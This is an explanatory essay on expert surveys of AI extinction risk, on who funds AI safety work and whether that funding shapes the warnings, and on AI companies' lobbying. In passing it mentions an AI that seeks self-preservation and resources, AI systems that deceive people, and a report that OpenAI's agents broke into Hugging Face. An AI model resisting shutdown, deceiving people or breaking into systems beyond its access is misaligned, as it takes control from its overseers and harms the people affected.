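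Researchers' worries depend partly on their beliefs about AGI. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group worried about hype far more often (10%, compared with 2%).

### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning, most of them academics, to find out what separates worried experts from sceptical ones. Their opinions formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, which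 would develop a drive to preserve itself.

This suggests that the disagreement is more about whether AI will remain a tool or become an agent than about numerical estimates. The main danger from a tool comes from the people who use it, which is the danger most of UCL's respondents named, but an agent could do harm even if its users mean well.

Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either camp. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements, presumably because they thought the danger was real but exaggerated.

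Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. This idea is central to the argument that AI could be dangerous without anyone intending harm, but 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. A third said the same of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people want. The least worried experts tended to know the least about these ideas.

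Field concludes that advocates should begin by explaining the basic concepts. That assumes ignorance causes the lack of worry, but it is just as plausible that people who find the danger far-fetched don't bother to learn its vocabulary. About ten of the 111 respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. They knew the terms and were much more worried than the rest, so they alone could account for part of the link between familiarity and worry. Experts can also be unfamiliar with specialised terms in their own field. Of the respondents, 41% had never heard of Markov random fields, a machine learning tool, or knew only the name. Only 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

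AI Impacts' larger survey gives a further reason to doubt that exposure to the arguments matters much. Researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave extinction the same median probability as everyone else did. Their median should have been much lower if exposure made a large difference.

### Experts compared with the public

Researchers differ from the public more in their hopes for AI than in their fears. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey by Britain's national statistics office. Fewer than 1% of AI researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. But when choosing harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and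 cybercrime.

Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public in April 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about the technology, but both groups wanted more regulation. In another comparison they cite, 41% of AI scientists and 21% of the public expected both high risks and high benefits. A scientist who expects both could, without contradiction, support AI research, want strict rules and give extinction a 5% chance.

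In AI Impacts' survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers who take the risk of extinction seriously may not share the public's reasons for fearing it.

### Tournaments and panels of forecasters

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting its consequences. So in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both groups estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other.

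*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI specialists' median estimate from the tournament, roughly a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

It isn't clear which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Specialists understand the technology better, but people who already fear AI may be more likely to specialise in its risks. Even the lower estimate, 0.38%, is about a 1 in 260 chance, which is far from negligible.

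The institute has since set up a standing panel that surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month and compares their forecasts with the public's (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its published forecasts mostly concern what AI will be able to do and how quickly people will adopt it, so they can be checked within a few years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey wave that began in April 2026. The panel estimated when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters therefore expected faster progress than experts did. If they still consider extinction less likely than experts do, as they did in 2022, slow expected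 progress can't be the reason. They would have to think that people will keep powerful AI under control, or that extinction is very hard to bring about.

Survey answers can also easily be mistaken for probabilities. The panel asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers pointed out that predicting other people's opinions is a different task.

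In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI in a Delphi study. In this method, people give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons.

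"Catastrophe" meant something much milder than extinction in this study, so these numbers are less alarming than they look beside a 5% chance of extinction at some unspecified time. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a loss of over $100 billion with no deaths. The study therefore suggests that experts expect serious harm soon, but provides little evidence about human survival. The estimates for inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that society would take practical precautions.

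People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates than the field as a whole. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leading figures in that community, gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
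| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, no date | 5% |
| Summit on Existential Security attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 40–60% |

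The questions differ too much for exact comparison, but the groups' estimates range over a factor of more than 100. Any claim about what "experts" believe about extinction therefore depends heavily on who counts as an expert. The table gives some support to both sides of the argument about advocates, because the most committed people are far more worried than ordinary researchers, but ordinary researchers' estimates are still well above zero.

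### What signed statements can show

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI on the same level as pandemics and nuclear war. Over 350 AI experts and public figures signed it, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

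The sentence doesn't give a probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could honestly sign it. It also doesn't commit signatories to any policy, which allowed both people building advanced AI and people who wanted to stop them to sign.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence asked for much more. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The statement has more than 100,000 signatures, but anyone could add their name, so the total is evidence of public support and tells us little about what experts think.

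The signatures are useful evidence that the worry extends beyond one network. Hinton and Bengio had built their careers long before AI safety had wealthy donors, and Bannon is not an effective altruist. A sceptic could answer that the organisers came from that network, wrote the texts and chose whom to approach. That would explain why so many people signed the same text at once, but not why eminent scientists with reputations to lose were willing to sign.

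Signatures don't show how much of the field agrees. UCL's researchers found that 165,226 people wrote papers on AI over a period of about four years. Even if all 350 people in the 2023 count were among them, they would make up 0.2%. The other 99.8% include people who disagreed, people who agreed but dislike petitions, and people nobody asked.

Advocates sometimes treat the 2023 statement as proof of agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites the statement and the 38% of AI Impacts' respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. But the other 62% gave such outcomes a lower chance, and the question covered every possible cause, including humans misusing AI.

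Respondents to the same survey came closer to a consensus on a more modest point, with 70% wanting society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. After reading a summary of the alignment problem, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but most did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

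## Who pays for the warnings

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna pay for most philanthropic work on AI safety, mainly through Coefficient Giving. It gave $409 million in 2025, about 72% of the $566 million that eight funders gave in total. Research and training received far more of this money than campaigns aimed at the public.

### The main donors and recipients

The annual figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers from Manifund, a small funder in the field. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money appears twice because funders also give to each other. The last column shows the totals published in October 2026 by Weiss-Blatt, the researcher Sacks relied on.

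| Funder | Where its money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Weiss-Blatt's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $409m | $1bn | $2.034bn |
| Future of Life Institute and affiliates | Vitalik Buterin and Elon Musk, among others | $7m in grants | | $486.2m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m | $216m |
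| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30m | $100m | $112.4m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m | $30m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m | |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | |

Manifund expects 13 funders to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than three times the 2025 amount. Coefficient's share would fall to 54%, partly because of the OpenAI Foundation. By November, the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

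Money often passes through several intermediaries. In August 2023, four people, including Hubinger of Anthropic, gave $143,000 through Manifund to start Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes a later $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses. Timaeus then merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, according to *Regranting in 2026*.

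Funders also pay to bring people into the field. Open Philanthropy lists grants of $100,000 for a course at Berkeley on finding flaws in AI systems and $461,069 for Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in EU technology policy. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. BlueDot has made 1,276 small grants of its own, totalling $9.15 million. Other fellowships place newcomers on research projects. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg calls each project a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

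Some of the money goes to journalism. The Tarbell Center pays reporters to cover AI at established news outlets for up to two years. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, lists reporters placed at NBC News, Bloomberg, TIME and The Guardian. In October 2026 a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement announced that it would spend $10 million on coverage of AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).

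The best-known public campaigns come from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* says all three work with online creators. The Future of Life Institute also makes grants. It lists eight for 2025, totaling $7.08 million, including $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment.

### How much goes to research

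In 2025, Coefficient committed $351 million, most of its AI spending, to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations). Not all of the money went to research. Its open call for "capacity-building" projects covers media as well as courses and office space.

Its largest known AI safety grants of 2026 are mainly for research. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, it gave more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which tests methods for keeping AI systems under control, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These three grants total about 24 times the $10 million that Tani reported for journalism. Other funders support research too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers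 of one research group.

This is a good reply to the claim that all AI safety funding pays for propaganda, but a weaker one to the claim that the network influenced public opinion, because persuasion can be cheap, as the 2023 open letters were. Even if only a twentieth of the money expected for 2026 went to advocacy, that would be more than $90 million.

Research can also frighten people. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An accurate report on such a break-in may alarm readers more than an advertisement would, even though the grant that funded it was for technical work.

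### What Weiss-Blatt's total contains

Weiss-Blatt's five figures add up to $2.879 billion, and Coefficient accounts for 71% of it. The total combines past grants with commitments projected for 2026 and transfers between affiliated organisations.

Weiss-Blatt's $30 million for Schmidt Sciences equals the $10 million Schmidt Sciences gave in 2025 plus the $20 million expected for 2026. If she also counted the full 2026 amounts for Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic, her total would divide roughly as follows.

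| Part of the total | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants up to the end of 2025 | $1.21bn | 42% |
| Money for 2026, partly paid or announced | $1.18bn | 41% |
| The Future of Life Institute network | $0.49bn | 17% |

About half of the 2026 money had been granted or recommended by November. Coefficient's public database showed $287 million in grants for the year, and the three research grants described above, which the database omits, bring that to about $527 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended a further $63 million. The remaining $590 million or so was still only expected. Coefficient's planned $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general, so some of it may go to preventing pandemics.

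The Future of Life Institute figure is the hardest to interpret. When one affiliate passes $100 million to another, which then spends it, a total that counts both the transfer and the spending comes to $200 million. Weiss-Blatt earlier put the institute's money at $665 million, $179 million more than she now gives for the whole network. A running total of grants can't shrink, so the two figures must measure different things, and at least one probably describes money the institute received or held.

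The total also leaves out funders other than the five, such as Longview, which gave about $60 million in 2025. Weiss-Blatt's method may both overstate what the five have spent and miss part of the field's money.

Her conclusion that the funding is concentrated is better supported than her total. Coefficient's share is 71% in her figures and 72% in Manifund's for 2025. Moskovitz's own share is slightly larger than Coefficient's figures suggest, because he also pays for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

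### Why other totals are so different

In 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on the field since 2014. Her sources were the funders' websites and public grant databases. In a later post, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she noted that neither this figure nor an updated one of $883 million included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it more than doubled the first total, to about $1.1 billion, and raised the second to about $1.5 billion.

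People inside the field have produced a figure close to her latest total. *Announcing Trace* introduces a database of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding from over 700 funders, going back to 2003. This only weakly confirms her total, because the two figures cover different funders and periods. Trace also includes rough estimates and some grants for animal welfare. Much of its data comes from funders' databases and US tax filings, and Manifund, which runs it, cautions that an AI system assigned most of the cause labels.

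The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a much higher figure. According to the New York Post, it found that a tight network around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the Post's account and calls it deceptive.

The $5.9 billion is more than twice what Trace records for the entire field since 2003. It probably includes what the donors gave to other causes. Longterm Wiki puts Coefficient's grants for all causes since 2014 at over $4 billion. Some of Coefficient's money goes to global health and cannot have made anyone afraid of AI. In July 2026 Coefficient announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*), and its largest single grant was for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.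 It paid $212 million of that grant's $276 million, according to Coefficient Giving (2026).

The Post also mentions $611 million in donations to candidates, political groups that don't disclose their donors, and AI safety organisations. If this is part of the $5.9 billion, about nine tenths of the total went elsewhere.

The $37.8 billion seems to come from Anthropic. In January 2026 the company's seven co-founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned essay on the field's finances, estimated from reported ownership stakes that this could amount to exactly that sum. The pledge named no recipients, so counting all of it as money for warnings assumes that the founders will give nothing to medicine, poverty relief or any other cause.

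### The incentive argument

Critics argue that funding for AI safety sustains itself. Grants pay for jobs in the field, people in those jobs do better when the danger looks large, and alarm about the danger attracts more grants. This can happen without anyone lying. An essay quoted in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* calls the result a trap that nobody chose, in which organisations that suit the funders grow and others decline.

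Grants create jobs. BlueDot offers people up to $200,000 to switch to careers in AI safety or in preventing biological disasters, and its staff grew from 6 to 20 in six months. Coefficient's Project Tailwind seeks founders for new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Sometimes a funder writes a proposal for a new group and then looks for someone to run it, which *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls "active grantmaking".

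Some of these jobs reward alarm more than others. AIGSI and AISGF, two linked advocacy groups, promote their work by describing how well their chatbot convinces people that AI "might literally kill everyone". They report that users moved, on average, nearly halfway to completely changing their minds. Groups like these would struggle to raise money if they concluded that the danger was small.

Researchers have more mixed incentives. A study that finds dangerous behaviour will probably get more attention than one that finds none, but funders also want solutions, so a method that makes AI safer counts as a success. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, said a shortage of specialist staff had limited its giving. He was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding, which suggests that alarm alone was not enough to win a grant.

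Groups that test AI models also have a reason to sound less alarmed. METR, a nonprofit that tests models before release, depends on companies to give it access voluntarily, and a harsh report could put that access at risk.

The claim that alarm attracts grants has the least support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organised $33 million in gifts in 2023, the year of the open letters, then $41 million and $35 million in the next two years. The total jumped to $64 million in 2026 mainly because Moskovitz joined. Tallinn contributed $34 million to the main 2026 round, about what the whole fund had given the year before, although he also promised $10 million to a new funder, Lightcone Commons. Another established fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025.

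Big announcements followed the warnings of September 2026. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety six days after Coxon's post. He had probably started planning the fund before the post, because few people plan one of that size in under a week and his foundation had supported the field since 2023.

Nearly all the money comes from a few very rich people, most of whom were convinced years ago. Public alarm therefore adds little funding unless it also moves these donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* gives other reasons for expansion, including that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, wants to give faster and that the AI boom is creating new wealth.

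Some funders also avoid inflammatory work. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds says it won't recommend money for projects likely to "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommended grant over the recipient's public statements. A rule like this restrains tone, but funded projects can still warn of human extinction in calm language.

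### Selection or distortion

Defenders of the field reply that funders supported people who were already worried. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016. About $9 million went to AI safety in 2017, far too little to have changed the views of a whole profession. But this shows only that moderate concern came before the money, not why people at the centre of the AI safety community give estimates of around 25%.

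Those higher figures could reflect who joins the field and who stays, even if nobody changed their mind. Funders are open about their beliefs. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* begins from the risk that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes looking only for work that might delay or prevent a superintelligence hostile to human interests. People who think these dangers are nonsense are unlikely to apply, and those who become less worried after joining have a reason to leave.

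Funding would distort the warnings if it changed what people believe or are willing to say. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation that closed, said there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million, so he may be bitter. Still, when one funder provides most of the money, researchers have good reason to guess what it wants to hear.

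Open Philanthropy even paid for research into its own assumptions. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls joining a new team there in 2019 that investigated the hypotheses "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Examining such beliefs is better than taking them for granted, but the investigators worked for an organisation that already had a large programme on AI risk, which a reassuring answer would have undermined.

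Comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out would help separate the two explanations. Researchers would ask both groups for their p(doom) before the decision and again two years later. The effect of funding would be

(*G*₂ − *G*₁) − (*N*₂ − *N*₁),

where *G* is the average answer of people who got grants, *N* is the average of those who just missed one, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Suppose grantees went from 20% to 25% and the others from 20% to 24%. Funding would then account for one point. The other four would reflect something that affected both groups, such as progress in AI, and the high starting level would reflect selection.

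The data for such a study could exist. In 2026 the programme grantmaking.ai received 581 applications, its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33. If all the funded projects had endorsements, 58 endorsed projects got nothing and would make a natural comparison group. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so it could miss a small or even moderate distortion. Unsuccessful applicants may also hope for a grant next year, which would give them the same reason to sound worried and make the effect of funding look smaller than it is.

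Another test is whether people stay worried after they lose their funding. The collapse of FTX in 2022 removed about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to its tax filings, though it kept working and spent $2.9 million in 2024. If former grantees became calmer once they no longer depended on the money, that would point to distortion. If they stayed equally worried after moving to unrelated jobs, selection would be the better explanation.

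To test whether donor funding makes news stories more alarming, one could compare articles by reporters on Tarbell salaries with articles on the same events by colleagues at the same outlets. A list of placements shows only that donors paid for reporting.

Funding affects public debate even when it only selects people who already hold a view. If donors pay 1,000 people to work on a danger and nobody pays those who think it is small, journalists and legislators will hear mostly from the first group. They will get a misleading impression of how opinion is divided, even if every speaker is sincere.

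### Donors' shares in AI companies

Some of the people who pay for the warnings also own parts of the companies the warnings are about. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and observes its board meetings. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's staff in January 2025. Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic later that year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants.

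Kevin Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, calculated from his own analysis of the finances that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He argues that Anthropic's success makes the funders richer, which pays for more warnings, which create demand for the safety testing that Anthropic recommends. He also says that METR can't afford to see Anthropic fail. But METR deliberately looked for money outside the usual network, and its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, so his argument applies less to METR than to groups that rely on Coefficient.

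*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The listing raised the value of the co-founders' pledge to $112 billion, almost three times the Bull Moose Project's figure, without any new promise from them. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) argues that many of the newly rich staff are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement.

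Very little of this new wealth can have reached advocates yet, so it can't explain the worry that polls found in 2023 or in September 2026. Much of it may go to other causes, since charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes.

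Donors who own Anthropic shares can afford more grants, including grants for warnings, when the company's value rises. But if a warning led to strict regulation and the share price fell by 10%, a $7.7 billion holding would lose $770 million, nearly twice what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. A donor who wanted to protect that money would favour mild warnings, or rules that Anthropic could easily meet.

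Tallinn's public positions don't fit that reluctance. His funding priorities include speed limits on AI development, committees with a veto, and off-switches, all of which could cost Anthropic money. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies on safety. SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, though Anthropic still ranks first. A shareholder can therefore fund criticism. But funders rarely publish the applications they reject, so these examples don't show which harsher projects donors may have declined.

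In October 2026 Coefficient said that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep their AI policy work independent of any financial interest. It isn't clear whether the rule covers Anthropic shares that Good Ventures already held. If covered shares fall in price, the charity loses money instead of the funder, so the funder has less reason to protect the company.

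A crash in AI shares would test how far the warnings depend on this wealth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their money in AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. In such a crash, advocates would lose funding just as AI companies lost the means to build more powerful systems. It would then be easier to see which advocates kept giving the same warnings without being paid.

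## What AI companies gain from warnings, and what they spend against them

Critics of the AI companies say that talk of extinction makes their products look powerful and leads to rules that hurt smaller competitors. The companies' conduct only partly supports this argument. The heads of a few leading AI developers warn about extinction, but most of the biggest technology companies have played down the danger. In the 2026 US elections, OpenAI's president was among the main donors to the largest network opposing strict AI rules.

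### How a warning could make money

An executive who says a product could wipe out humanity is also saying it is extremely powerful. Investors may conclude that the company is worth a great deal, and customers may want the product before their competitors have it.

Companies could also gain through regulation. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* (November 2023) argues that alarm pushes politicians towards strict oversight, which big companies can afford because they already have compliance departments. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, told the site that people warning of doom could be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms". Tan has an interest too, since start-ups would bear much of the cost. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, accused large companies of creating the fear because they didn't want to compete with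 open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Ahmed (2026) made a similar charge in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, published in the British newspaper Byline Times a week after Coxon's resignation.

This argument depends on which companies have to comply. Suppose a rule makes every AI company pay $5 million a year for safety audits. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on audits, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. If the rule covers only models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, the start-up pays nothing and the big company gains no advantage over it.

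Economists call this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", a name Bruce Yandle gave it in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial reason to help because the same laws closed legal shops for the day. The two groups didn't have to deceive each other or even meet.

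In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers. Under this model the campaigners can be sincere, which makes it more plausible than a conspiracy. One can't use it to judge whether a rule is good, because a ban can prevent real harm and still enrich someone. It can be tested, though, since a company that expects to profit from a rule should support it, or at least not pay to defeat it.

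In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, argues that AI companies benefit from warnings by avoiding regulation. He says their executives talk about future catastrophes so that lawmakers will focus less on discrimination and deepfakes. He compares them with cigarette company executives, who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a pause in 2023 and then didn't pause. In September that year, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised American companies' voluntary rules in the same speech. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

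This sequence doesn't show that the warnings caused the change, since von der Leyen could have had other reasons, such as helping European companies compete. The law the EU adopted in 2024 also included new duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which doesn't fit a successful strategy of keeping regulators away. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives planned the strategy together and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

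Tan expects the warnings to produce strict rules, while Kayser-Bril thinks they produce weak ones. A critic who switches between these two views can take almost any outcome as evidence of a commercial motive. Executives' statements and the laws they have supported are a better test of that motive.

### Which executives warn

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Most other companies that profit from AI played down the danger instead, which suggests that such warnings are not good advertising for AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and replied "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018.

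Jensen Huang of Nvidia had perhaps the most to gain from excitement about AI. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Yet Huang told The New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and he compared it to a microwave oven. As of late 2024, Musk was the only head of one of the largest technology companies who had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

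A defender of the advertising theory could reply that the giants already had customers and money, while specialist companies such as OpenAI had to convince investors they were building something enormous. The giants also had more to lose from frightened regulators. Zuckerberg seems to have worried about this. The journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. But company size can't explain everything. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement although Nadella wasn't worried, which looks more like a difference of opinion than a sales strategy.

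Warnings that executives gave before they had an AI product to sell are stronger evidence of sincerity. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The warning may still have been useful to him, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI safely, and the danger gave donors and researchers a reason to support it.

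Altman's tone softened as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming "intelligence age" didn't mention extinction. Amodei published a long essay about AI's benefits that October. One would expect this pattern if fear helps a young company raise money and later becomes a liability, but also if executives grew more hopeful, or if investors and lawyers told them to be careful.

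The warnings then returned. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed finding ways to "pace" the development of the most advanced AI, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had supported the same idea in July. By then the companies hardly needed fear to attract investors, who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion two months later. But slower development could still benefit the leading companies, because they are more likely to stay ahead if every company has to slow down.

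### Which laws the companies supported

The best evidence for the regulatory argument is that Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. Ng called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea". A licence that only rich companies could obtain would protect them from smaller competitors.

When lawmakers proposed binding rules, though, OpenAI opposed them. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The threshold would have exempted most small companies, so the bill would have applied mainly to the leading ones. Their opposition shows that they didn't want to bear the cost, but they might still welcome a law that cost their rivals more.

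Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to the bill and then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes federal efforts to freeze state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards (KERA News, 2026). The gift put Anthropic in direct opposition to Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

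In Yandle's model, the bootlegger helps the Baptists or stays quiet. Brockman helped fund the Baptists' opponents, so the model fits OpenAI badly. It fits Anthropic better, because mandatory testing would cost less for a company that already tests its models heavily than for a less careful rival. But the rivals it would burden are mostly giants such as Google and Meta, not the start-ups that Tan worries about. Anthropic's conduct is also equally consistent with believing its own warnings.

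### Spending on the 2026 elections

Most AI money in the elections for Congress came through two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Both accept some rules, such as protections for children online.

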